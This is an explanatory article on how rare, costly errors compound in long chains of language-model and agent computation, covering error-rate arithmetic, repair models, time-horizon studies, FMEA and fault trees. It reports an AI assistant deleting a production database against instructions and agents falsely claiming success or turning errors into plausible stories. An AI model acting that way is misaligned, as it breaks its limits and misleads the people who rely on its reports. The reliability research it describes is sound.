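# Monitoring and recovery for rare, costly errors in long chains of learned computation

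## What long chains of learned computation are and why rare errors matter in them

A long chain of learned computation is a task that a trained neural network carries out in many steps, each using the results of earlier steps. Examples include a language model that writes a mathematical proof line by line, a customer-service system that looks up an order, reads the refund policy and issues a payment, and a programming assistant that edits and tests a large body of code for several hours. These chains range from a few dozen steps to more than a million in one published experiment.

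Most of these steps go right, but the few wrong ones matter because later steps build on earlier ones, so a single mistake can spoil everything after it. Many of these systems also delete files, move money and send messages, and occasionally they make a costly error, meaning one whose loss is many times the cost of carrying out the task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

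### Learned computation and ordinary software

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. For example, a payroll program that withholds 20% tax contains a line that multiplies gross pay by 0.2. Anyone with access to the code can read that line, and a tester who finds it right for one salary has good reason to expect it to be right for others. If the line is wrong, it is wrong in the same way for every employee, and correcting it once fixes the error for all of them.

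Instead of such a line, a neural network has layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength set by a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes on examples, so the model learns the task from data rather than from hand-written instructions. A network may learn to work out 20% of a salary and do it correctly thousands of times, but its weights contain no statement of the rule that an engineer could check. Its past success gives only statistical grounds for expecting the next answer to be right. Language models usually add randomness because they draw each piece of text from a probability distribution, so a model can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly another.

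This changes what testing can achieve. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists several of the difficulties in its AI Risk Management Framework (2023): developers find it hard to determine what to test and to predict how large pre-trained models will fail, and they can detect some side effects only with statistical measures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) contrasts today's models with expert systems, an earlier kind of AI that applied explicit rules that people could inspect. A modern generative model produces a sequence of intermediate assertions that can be unsound even when the final answer is correct.

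Ordinary programs also contain bugs, and hardware often loses or flips single bits. Engineers long ago built error correction into memory and communication, so everyone else can treat the hardware as if it made no errors. A language model by itself has no such correction, and whoever deploys one has to decide whether to add it.

### Steps, runs, agents and verifiers

A step is one unit of the chain whose output later steps use, such as one inference in a written argument or one action on a computer. The analyst chooses how finely to divide the work. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave language models the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They counted each move as a step, so the shortest solution with twenty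 disks has 1,048,575 steps. Interpreting an error rate requires knowing the size of the step. A system that fails one task in ten has an error rate of 10% if the whole task counts as a step, but about 0.1% if the task counts as a hundred equally risky steps.

A run, which many papers call a trajectory, is one complete execution of a task. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, calls a tool such as a search engine or a payment service, reads the result and chooses again. Many models also write out reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. When handling a refund, for example, a model might write that the airline cancelled the flight, the policy allows a full refund and the fare was $240. Each of these inferences is a step, and a mistake in any of them can make the payment wrong.

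A verifier judges whether a step or result is correct. It may be a person, another model, or a program, such as a test suite for new code. Verifiers sometimes pass bad steps or reject good ones.

### Deep and wide systems

A system is deep when a run contains many steps in sequence, with later steps depending on earlier ones. Similarly, if a driver following a list of forty turns without a map takes a wrong turn at the fifth junction, the other thirty-five instructions will lead to the wrong place, even if the driver follows them carefully.

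A system is wide when many copies or branches work at once, as in a sorting office that handles a million letters a day. A misread postcode sends only one letter astray, but the office is responsible for all the letters and will lose some every week.

The arithmetic of a deep system starts from the per-step error rate e, the probability that a step goes wrong when everything before it was right. Suppose that nothing repairs an error once it has happened. The run is clean only if step 1 goes right, step 2 goes right after it, and so on to step n. By the chain rule of probability, which *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) applies to questions that need several inferences, the chance of a clean run is the product of these n conditional probabilities. If every one of them equals 1 − e, the product is

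(1 − e)^n

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves the same formula, assuming that errors at different steps are independent and that the final answer is right if and only if every step is right. It also gives the upper bound exp(−en), which is easier to work with and almost equal to the exact value for small e. The table shows the share of clean runs for several error rates and lengths.

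| Per-step error rate | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

The chance of an error-free run depends almost entirely on the product of the error rate e and the number of steps n, so it is about 37% whenever n equals 1/e. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore leaves about 37% of 1,000-step runs free of errors, and raising that share to 90% requires a rate of about 1 in 9,500. Halving the error rate doubles the number of steps a system can complete with the same chance of success. Meyerson and colleagues say that an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would be a great result on a traditional benchmark, but on the twenty-disk puzzle it would leave less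 than one chance in 10^455 of a perfect run. Their own system completed the puzzle without an error, but only after they had split it into single moves and had the system choose each move by a vote among repeated attempts.

Reliability engineers use the same product for components in series. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) credits the AI researcher Yann LeCun with extending the argument to language models in 2023, but argues that the formula is imprecise when errors are not independent. Real chains can do better or worse than it predicts. The formula also assumes that every step must be right. Meyerson and colleagues accept that a large real task may survive a few errors, and they chose the puzzle because it allows none.

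For a wide system, the relevant probability is that at least one of many runs fails. If each of N runs fails independently with probability q, this probability is 1 − (1 − q)^N. If a fault strikes one run in a million and a service makes a million runs a day, it will cause one failure a day on average. The chance of at least one failure is 63% on any given day and 99.9% over a week. A developer who tests the service on 1,000 runs before release has a 0.1% chance of seeing the fault.

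This gap between testing and use is normal. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. They studied harmful outputs such as instructions for making dangerous chemicals, but their version of the formula holds for any fault. It lets the failure probability differ from query to query, so the chance of at least one failure becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is the failure probability of one query. This matters because "one in a million" can mean that every run carries the same tiny risk, or that nearly all runs are safe and one unusual input in a million fails almost every time. Jones and colleagues report that the risk often comes mainly from the few queries with the highest failure probabilities.

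Many services run long chains of computation many times a day. A service with a million runs a day and a hundred steps per run carries out a hundred million steps a day, so even a per-step error rate of 1 in 100 million produces one error a day on average.

### How often, how costly, and whether anyone notices

The figures below, invented for an agent that handles refunds, separate three things that people often conflate when they discuss reliability: how often errors occur, how much each one costs, and how likely somebody is to notice it.

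| Error | How often | Loss each time | Average loss per run | Who notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misspells a customer's name | 1 run in 100 | $1 | 1 cent | The customer, at once |
| The agent promises a refund and never issues it | 1 run in 1,000 | $50 | 5 cents | The customer, weeks later |
| The agent deletes customer records | 1 run in 1 million | $2 million | $2 | Staff, when they next need the records |

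Deletion is ten thousand times rarer than misspelling but accounts for 97% of the average loss. A developer would save a dollar per run by halving the number of deletions, compared with half a cent for halving misspellings, but only the reduction in misspellings would visibly improve the success rate.

Success rates are nevertheless the usual score for agents. Rabanser and colleagues measure how often an agent violates its constraints separately from how much harm the violations do. They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would make an agent look acceptable even if it behaved well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%. Pan and colleagues describe most agent failures as benign and some as catastrophic. They also warn that incident reports seldom record how much a system was used, so ten failures could come from a hundred runs or from ten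 million.

In real use, the potential for loss can be concentrated in a small share of an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents, in settings from sorting email to cyber espionage. According to the newsletter Latent Space, only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared irreversible, and about 73% appeared to have a human involved. At that rate, an agent that makes a thousand calls would make about eight irreversible ones. Most irreversible calls may be correct, so the 0.8% figure measures the opportunity for lasting damage rather than how often it occurs.

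A silent error produces no failure message, so the run continues from a wrong state, whereas a crash stops the run. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that confirmed a $686 refund to the customer's card when the database had no record of one. Advani studied 9,876 runs of a customer-service benchmark, with models from eight families, and looked for failed runs in which the agent's last message claimed success. In the airline and retail tasks, the agents failed in 22% of runs and falsely claimed success in about 10% of all runs. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently, they failed in 11% of runs and falsely claimed success in 0.4% of all runs.

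These counts are approximate, because Advani sorted the closing messages by matching phrases and could not classify about a fifth of the failures. Only the telecom tasks gave the customer a way to check, so the gap may have other causes. In a second benchmark, coding agents built on older models such as GPT-4o entered a verdict on their own work in a database, so the results did not depend on the wording of messages. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a verdict, 75.8% were marked "success".

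Silent errors also enter a run from outside. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) examines web services that return a wrong number in a well-formed reply with a success status code. Agents warned about such a number still reported it in 64.4% of runs, so a warning prevents little unless something makes the agent act on it.

The language model can also make an error harder to see. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) follows a personal-assistant system in daily use since March 2026, and calls cases "fail-plausible" when the model turned an error into a fluent, believable account for the user. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks, which shows that a large set of conventional tests can leave such cases undetected. The paper covers only one system, so it cannot show how common they are elsewhere.

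### Risk and the price of protection

Reliability engineering, the study of how long equipment works without failing, dealt with rare and very large losses long before language models existed. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), written after a well-known safety study of nuclear reactors, defined a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. It defined risk as the full list of scenarios, each with its likelihood and consequence. Kaplan and Garrick rejected the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance whenever the two products match. They also included a scenario called "other" to cover whatever the analyst had failed to think of.

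To protect against these losses, a developer can use monitoring, detection and recovery. Monitoring means watching a run while it happens, detection means recognising an error in time to act, and recovery means returning the run, and where possible anything it has changed in the world, to a sound state. All three take money or time on every run, including the great majority in which nothing goes wrong. This has to be weighed against the value of preventing a rare but large loss. In the refund example, perfect protection against deleted records would be worth $2 a run on average, and more to a firm that one such loss would bankrupt. Real monitors, however, miss some errors and interrupt some sound runs. The figure of one in a million is also an estimate, for an event that the developer may never have seen in testing.

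## How one wrong step affects the steps after it

The formula (1 − e)^n estimates the chance that a run ends correctly, assuming that the error rate stays constant and that no errors are repaired. In real chains, a model may become less accurate as the run goes on, and it may also detect and correct its mistakes.

### A model with repair

Suppose that after each step a run is in either a right or a wrong state. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) describes such a chain with two probabilities. Each step introduces a new error with probability g and repairs an inherited error, if there is one, with probability r. In the paper, r is the chance that a check catches the error, but the same algebra applies when a model corrects its own mistake.

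Let m(t) be the chance that the state is wrong after step t. The state after the next step is wrong if a fresh error arises, which has probability g. It is also wrong if no fresh error arises but an old one survives, which has probability (1 − g)(1 − r)m(t). Adding the two gives

m(t + 1) = g + (1 − g)(1 − r) m(t)

After many steps m stops changing. Writing m for both m(t) and m(t + 1) and solving the equation gives the value at which it settles:

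m = g / (g + r − gr)

When r is much larger than g, the run spends about g/r of its time in a wrong state, because errors occur at a rate of g per step and each lasts about 1/r steps. The table shows the chance of being in a wrong state when g = 0.001 and the run starts in a right one.

| Chance of repair per step | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
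| 0.001 | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Without repair, the chance of a wrong state climbs towards 100%, as the original formula predicts. With a 10% chance of repair at each step, it stays near 1% however long the run is. Even if every step repaired all the errors it inherited, the chance would still be g, because the latest step may have introduced a mistake that no later step has had time to fix.

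A run with a 1% chance of ending in a wrong state can still do harm along the way. Over 10,000 steps with r = 0.1, the run goes wrong about ten times and spends about a hundred steps in a wrong state. If an agent sends a payment during one of those steps, correcting its records later will not bring the money back.

Anand and Singh simulated 72 combinations of the two probabilities, and the results differed from the formula by at most 0.0029. The simulation followed the same rules as the formula, so the agreement confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about language models. To apply the formula, a developer needs to know whether g stays constant during a run and whether r is noticeably above zero.

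### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues designed a task in which every step is easy (*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, 2025). They gave a language model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

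Five of the seven models tested were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of its runs to contain a mistake.

The models made almost no errors when they only looked up numbers or only added two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to look up the numbers. A developer who tested lookup and addition separately would therefore have overestimated how well the models could combine them.

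To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns before asking for the total at turn 100. When every earlier answer in the record was correct, many models were still less accurate than at the start, so the length of the record alone reduced accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion weights, however, were nearly perfect. When the researchers inserted wrong totals, accuracy fell further, and it kept falling as the share of wrong totals rose, even in the largest models. Because the researchers chose which records contained errors, they could rule out differences in difficulty between runs as the cause.

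A language model's earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely, an effect called self-conditioning. This may happen because the model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which write out a chain of thought before each answer, did not show this effect. They were no less accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Showing other models only the most recent turns helped. When asked to recheck their totals, some Gemma models improved at first but then ran out of room for text, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic errors.

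A running total is an artificial task, so the researchers also read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures in one benchmark, 33% in another and 48% in the third resembled self-conditioning. These figures depend on how the researchers interpreted each case, since it is often unclear which step of a realistic task was wrong.

Self-conditioning does not reduce the chance of an error-free run, because such a run contains no earlier mistakes to imitate. It matters once a run has gone wrong. The repair model can include it by letting the chance of a fresh error rise from g to h while the state is wrong. The share of time in a wrong state then settles at

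g / (g + r(1 − h))

With g = 0.001 and r = 0.1, this share is about 1% if h equals g, 2% if h is 0.5 and 9% if h is 0.9. The true effect may be larger, because wrong answers can stay in the record after the model repairs the current state.

### How success falls on longer tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten openly available models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need and ran each one three times with each of two agent designs, 23,392 runs in total. The average success rates with the simpler design were as follows:

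| Time a person would need | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% |

Success on short tasks poorly predicted success on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, at 94.9%, but fell to 66.7% on the longest. DeepSeek V3 fell less, from 92.9% to 79.8%.

The kind of work also made a large difference. On a score that gives partial credit for finished parts of a task, software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. Part of the reason is that the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how many steps it has. Some document tasks that would take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks that would take about as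 long needed 15 to 25.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than independent errors would predict, but the data do not establish this as a general pattern. For Qwen3 30B, they treated a task of 30 to 120 minutes as four short tasks in a row and predicted a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33%. The model achieved 22.2%. But eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicts. DeepSeek V3, for example, succeeded in 84.8% of these tasks against a prediction of 74.5%. The factor of four used in these predictions is also a guess.

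At a fixed average error rate, error-free runs are more common when errors are positively correlated, meaning that an agent that has made one mistake tends to make another. This is a further problem for their explanation, which attributes the decline to that correlation. Suppose that 1% of all steps go wrong in a set of 100-step runs. If the errors are independent, 37% of the runs are error-free. If all the errors fall in one run out of every hundred, 99% are error-free.

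They also found that GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing the first part of the task in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. This suggests that the long tasks were harder from the start as well as longer. Accumulated errors cannot fully explain the increase unless the first parts of the long tasks were also much longer.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) avoided some of these difficulties by varying the number of steps within artificial tasks. Nine models tracked account balances, followed a variable through a series of assignments, or applied a sequence of edits to a short string. As steps were added, success fell most slowly on the variable task and fastest on the editing task, where one misapplied edit spoils everything that follows. In a fourth task, the models used a tool to follow a hidden chain of nodes, each of which revealed the next.

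A curve with a constant success rate per step fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. The alternatives were a straight line and a sudden drop, so this result does not prove that the error rate was constant. In long runs, the average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. On the hidden chain, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every run with two or four links, in 87% with eight and in 13% with sixteen. A constant error rate that gave 87% at eight links would have given 76% at sixteen.

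Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered after their first error, which implies a repair rate close to zero. The study used mostly older models, and its success rates on the hidden chain are consistent with only about fifteen runs each. Its projections for other benchmarks also need caution, because it gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects a 42% success rate over eight steps, but 0.61^8 is only 2%. The 42% could be an average of separate projections for strong and weak models, but it would then not describe any particular model.

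The two experiments with controlled tasks seem to conflict on whether shortening the history helps. Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy by hiding older turns, whereas Mittal found that success fell faster when the models saw a shortened history. The running-total task used by Sinha and colleagues needs only the latest total, so hiding older turns removes mistakes without removing anything useful. Mittal's shortened histories also removed earlier work that the models could have used. Whether shortening the history helps therefore depends on whether later steps need what was removed.

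### Why errors need not compound

*Beyond Exponential Decay* offers a reason why long outputs can succeed more often than (1 − e)^n suggests. It considers tokens, the words or fragments of words that a language model produces one at a time, and divides them into a few decisive ones and many that the surrounding text makes easy to predict. If k of n tokens are decisive, the chance of a correct output is approximately

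(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key is the error rate for decisive tokens and e_non is the much lower rate for the others. The paper cites a study in which about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended noticeably on distant context. To see what this could mean, take an output of 1,000 tokens with 90 decisive ones, an error rate of 1% for those and 1 in 100,000 for the rest. The chance of a correct output is then 40%. If all 1,000 tokens had an error rate of 1%, it would be 0.004%.

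How reliability changes with length depends on how k grows with n. If k grows with the logarithm of n, reliability falls as a power of n, which is much slower than exponential decay. If k grows with the square root of n, reliability falls faster than a power of n but more slowly than exponentially. If a task has a fixed number of decisions, reliability could level off, but only if the error rate for the other tokens keeps falling as the text gets longer. At a constant error rate of 1 in 100,000, a million of those tokens would almost certainly include an error.

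The paper assembles this model from earlier research and does not fit it to data. No experiment has yet measured k and both error rates on a single benchmark. The argument also gives little reason for optimism about tasks such as the running total, where every addition is decisive. Adding one wrong number corrupts the result, whereas an agent that reads a file twice has only wasted a step. It is therefore more useful for a developer to count the steps that the outcome depends on, which may be far fewer than the steps in the record.

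A long run can also succeed if the model repairs its errors. *Beyond Exponential Decay* describes self-correction during writing as routine, but it relies on reports by others and does not measure how often this happens. Mittal found that recovery was rare. The difference suggests that the repair rate depends heavily on the task. A programming agent that breaks a function may see a test fail a few steps later, while an agent that copies the wrong account number may never see anything that conflicts with it.

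### Early and late errors

*Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) introduces ASCoT, a correction method based on the claim that late errors do the most harm. In experiments that inserted mistakes at different points in chains of reasoning, later mistakes were more likely to make the final answer wrong. The paper suggests that early in a chain the model can still switch to another interpretation, so later steps can compensate for a mistake, whereas near the end it is following a single line of reasoning and is less likely to detect an error.

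The repair model would produce the same pattern even without any special weakness near the end. If each step repairs an earlier error with probability 0.1, an error made 50 steps before the end has about a 0.5% chance of surviving, compared with 59% for one made five steps before the end. In this model, late errors do more damage to the answer because fewer steps remain to correct them.

Liao, Herold and colleagues (2025), however, found that the first step of a long chain of thought had a disproportionate influence on the final answer, and that errors there could substantially lower the quality of later reasoning. This is plausible when the first step determines the method. For example, a student who sets up the wrong equation can solve it correctly and still get the wrong answer.

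Researchers often corrupt one step at a time and treat the resulting loss of accuracy as a measure of that step's importance. Garcia (2026) argues in *The Last Word Often Wins* that the format of the chains, especially how they end, can distort this measure. If the last line of a chain states the answer, for instance, a model may copy it. Changing that line would then cause a large loss of accuracy without showing that late reasoning is especially fragile.

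The evidence does not support a general rule for concentrating checks at the beginning or the end of a run. When an agent acts in the outside world during the run, an early error that goes uncorrected can affect many more of its actions than a late one, even if both are equally likely to make the final report wrong.

### Time horizons and half-lives

Researchers have also tried to infer how errors accumulate by comparing agents' success rates on tasks of different lengths. METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, summarises an agent's performance by its 50% time horizon. It estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of that time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the agent is expected to complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person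 two hours, not that it can work for two hours without an error.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

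The hazard at a given point is the failure rate among runs that have not already failed. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, the philosopher Toby Ord observed in 2025 that METR's data were explained well by a constant hazard for each minute a human would need to do the task. An agent would then have a half-life. If it completed half of all one-hour tasks, it would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This is the formula (1 − e)^n with minutes in place of steps.

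Later analyses fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if κ equals 1, rises with time if κ is above 1, and falls if κ is below 1. Zhao reports that Fergus Hamilton's 2026 analysis found κ values of 0.6 to 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then concluded that the hazard for AI agents declines as a task goes on.

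The shape of the hazard matters most when someone needs high reliability. With a constant hazard, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would reach 99% success on tasks of about nine minutes. With κ = 0.6, it would reach 99% only on tasks of about half a minute, because more of its failures would occur on short tasks.

### Why a success curve does not reveal the hazard

A falling curve of this kind can come from tasks of unequal difficulty, even if the hazard never changes within any task. Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy, with a 1% chance of failure in each ten-minute period, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. The average chance in the first period is 10.5%. By the eleventh period, it is 3% among the surviving runs, because nearly all of them are on easy tasks. An analyst who saw only the average would conclude that the agent had become more reliable as it worked.

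Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao proves how far it extends. For example, one curve in the paper is equally consistent with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Collecting more tasks would not resolve the ambiguity if the agent attempted each task only once.

Running an agent on each task more than once shows how much its chance of success varies between tasks, which the overall success rate does not show. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs on one-hour tasks. If it has an even chance on every task, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, both runs will succeed 50% of the time.

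Zhao turns this into a test. In the model, task i has a difficulty Z_i, and the agent succeeds with probability

p_i = exp(−Z_i (t/s)^k)

where k is the shape of the hazard within a task. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is p_i squared, which doubles the quantity in the exponent. Multiplying the task length t by 2^(1/k) would have the same effect. The chance of two successes on a task of length t therefore equals the chance of one success on a task of length 2^(1/k) t, whatever the distribution of difficulty.

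If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, since both involve two hours of exposure to failure. The equivalent single task lasts 1.4 hours if the hazard rises over time with k = 2, and four hours if it falls with k = 0.5. An analyst can estimate k by comparing the curve for two successes with the curve for one.

Zhao applied this method to two sets of METR's data, with 41,629 and 24,008 runs. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard, although the test could have missed one. In the older set, the estimates for the five strongest models suggested that the hazard rose on average. In the newer set, nine of the ten strongest models appeared to have a rising hazard in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks on which people had been timed.

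These conclusions assume that runs of the same task are independent, that the mix of easy and hard tasks does not change with length, and that the first hour of a two-hour task is like a complete one-hour task. If a faulty server spoils several runs at once, the runs will agree more often and the hazard may seem to rise when it does not. The third assumption cannot be tested with METR's data, which never include the same task at two lengths. A value of k above 1 could mean that errors compound during a run or that difficulty grows faster than human working time.

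### Measuring the effect in a particular system

A practitioner can remove much of this uncertainty by running the same task several times at several lengths. For example, an agent that reconciles invoices could be tested on the first 20, the first 40 and all 80 invoices in a batch. If it succeeds in 82% of runs with 20 invoices, a constant hazard implies success in 67% of runs with 40 and 45% with 80. A much lower result at 80 would suggest that errors become more frequent as the run continues, and a much higher one would suggest that the agent repairs some of its errors. The later invoices should be similar to the earlier ones, or the test will again mix the effects of length and difficulty.

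Ten runs at each length are enough to reveal a collapse but not to distinguish similar curves. At a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points with ten runs and 5 with a hundred. Several batches are also needed, because failures may be concentrated on particular inputs. Spreading the repeated runs over different days keeps a temporary fault from affecting all of them. It also helps to decide which tasks to repeat before seeing the results.

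A tester cannot distinguish fresh errors from failed repairs using the final success rate alone, so the tester needs to record when each run first goes wrong and whether it later returns to a correct state. The share of steps that go wrong after an entirely correct history gives g, which the tester can compare between the beginning and end of the run. The share of wrong states that the next step corrects gives r.

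If errors are too rare to observe in this way, the tester can insert one deliberately, such as a wrong invoice total, and watch what the agent does. Comparing these runs with runs of the same batch without the error shows whether the agent finds the mistake, carries it forward or makes further mistakes because of it. Inserting errors at several points also shows whether early or late ones do more harm in that system. This method measures what happens after an error but not how often errors will occur.

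## Listing the errors that would be costly

A log of every mistake an agent makes will contain mostly minor ones, because those are the most common. The first practical task is therefore to list what could go wrong and how much harm it would do, before measuring anything. The list shows which errors to count, which to insert deliberately in tests, and where a monitor might be worthwhile. Engineers usually build it using failure mode and effects analysis, which starts from the parts of a system, and fault trees, which start from a disaster and work back to its causes.

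### Failure mode and effects analysis

The US military published a procedure for failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, in 1949, and makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices still use versions of it. The analyst lists the ways each part of the system could fail, along with each failure's cause, its effect and what would reveal it. The analyst then rates each failure's severity, likelihood and chance of going unnoticed.

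Suppose a company asks an agent to move 200,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent writes a script that converts and copies the records, checks the copy, switches the company's website to the new database and deletes the old one. The figures below are invented.

| Failure | Loss if nobody catches it in time | Chance per migration | Chance that nobody catches it in time | Average loss per migration |
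|---|---|---|---|---|
| The script stops halfway | $50,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | $50 |
| The script drops records with unusual characters in the name | $40,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2 | $400 |
| The script swaps day and month in some dates | $100,000 | 1 in 100 | 3 in 10 | $300 |
| The agent sends test messages to real customers | $20,000 | 1 in 500 | Certain | $40 |
| The agent deletes the live database | $2 million | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10 | $1,000 |

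As in the refund example, deletion accounts for most of the average loss, here 56%.

The form needs the words "in time" because noticing an error does not always reduce the loss. Staff would notice a missing database within minutes, so if the form covered only whether a failure would go unnoticed, this one would be rated nearly harmless. But the loss depends on whether a usable backup exists when they notice. Nobody can recall a message once a customer has read it, so noticing the error after that does not reduce the loss.

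Instead of estimating dollars and probabilities, many firms score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores into a "risk priority number". Deletion might score 10, 3 and 4, and dropped records 5, 4 and 6. Both products are 120, although deletion costs fifty times as much. The scores only rank failures, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. In their joint 2019 handbook, the US and German car-industry bodies AIAG and VDA replaced the product with a table that gives most weight to severity.

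The safety score that Rabanser and colleagues use for agents compresses differences in a similar way. It weights violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so the worst counts four times as much as the mildest. In the migration, the largest loss is a hundred times the smallest. Rough estimates in money preserve such differences and can be used directly to decide how much to spend on checking.

Pan and colleagues drew up an FMEA for AI systems with twelve kinds of failure. For "unsafe actions", for example, they list ambiguous instructions, excess permissions and a mistaken target as causes, and attempts to run destructive commands as a warning sign. Their controls include narrower permissions, a separate check before each action, human confirmation and rollback. The table is a good source of ideas, but it has no severities or likelihoods, which depend on what the agent can reach in a particular company.

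### Fault trees

An analyst who considers one part at a time can miss disasters that happen only when several things go wrong together. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current and the technician follows it, although no single component seems to have failed.

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s to study the Minuteman missile's launch system. The analyst puts the disaster at the top and asks what could directly cause it, then repeats the question for each cause. The analyst joins causes with an AND if they must all occur, or with an OR if any one of them is enough.

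For the migration, the disaster is the permanent loss of customer records. It requires that the agent deletes the live database AND that no usable backup exists. The agent might delete the database because it mistakes it for a test copy (3 in 1,000 migrations) OR because it starts cleaning up before the copy is complete (2 in 1,000). The backup might be unusable because the nightly job has failed without anyone noticing (6%) OR because the file cannot be restored (4%). If the causes are rare and independent, their chances roughly add under an OR and multiply under an AND:

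(0.003 + 0.002) × (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.0005

Based on the table, the company would lose its records in about one migration in 2,000. Halving the chance of a bad backup would reduce this risk as much as halving the agent's deletions, and regular backup tests may well be easier to arrange.

Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose the agent's password also gives it access to the backups, and in half of the cases where it deletes the database it deletes the backups too. The chance of having no usable backup after a deletion is then 55% instead of 10%, and the company loses its records in one migration in 364. Reliability engineers call a single mistake that defeats both protections a common cause, and looking for one is often more valuable than refining the individual probabilities.

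Both methods depend on what the analyst can imagine, so Kaplan and Garrick's "other" scenario belongs at the end of the list, with some money or time set aside for it.

### Where rare errors come from

Random errors vary between attempts, so an agent might type the wrong table name once in a thousand migrations and get it right on the next try. Systematic errors recur whenever the same model is given the same input. If the model reads 03/04 as 4 March when the company meant 3 April, it will probably do so again when asked to check its work. Pan and colleagues point to experiments in which copies of the same model tended to fail together, so a second copy is a weaker check than its own error rate suggests.

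Tools and data can also mislead a model that reasons correctly. A web service may change the format of its replies, or an agent may rely on a note in its memory that is months out of date. The list should therefore include errors in the inputs to each step as well as errors in the agent's decisions.

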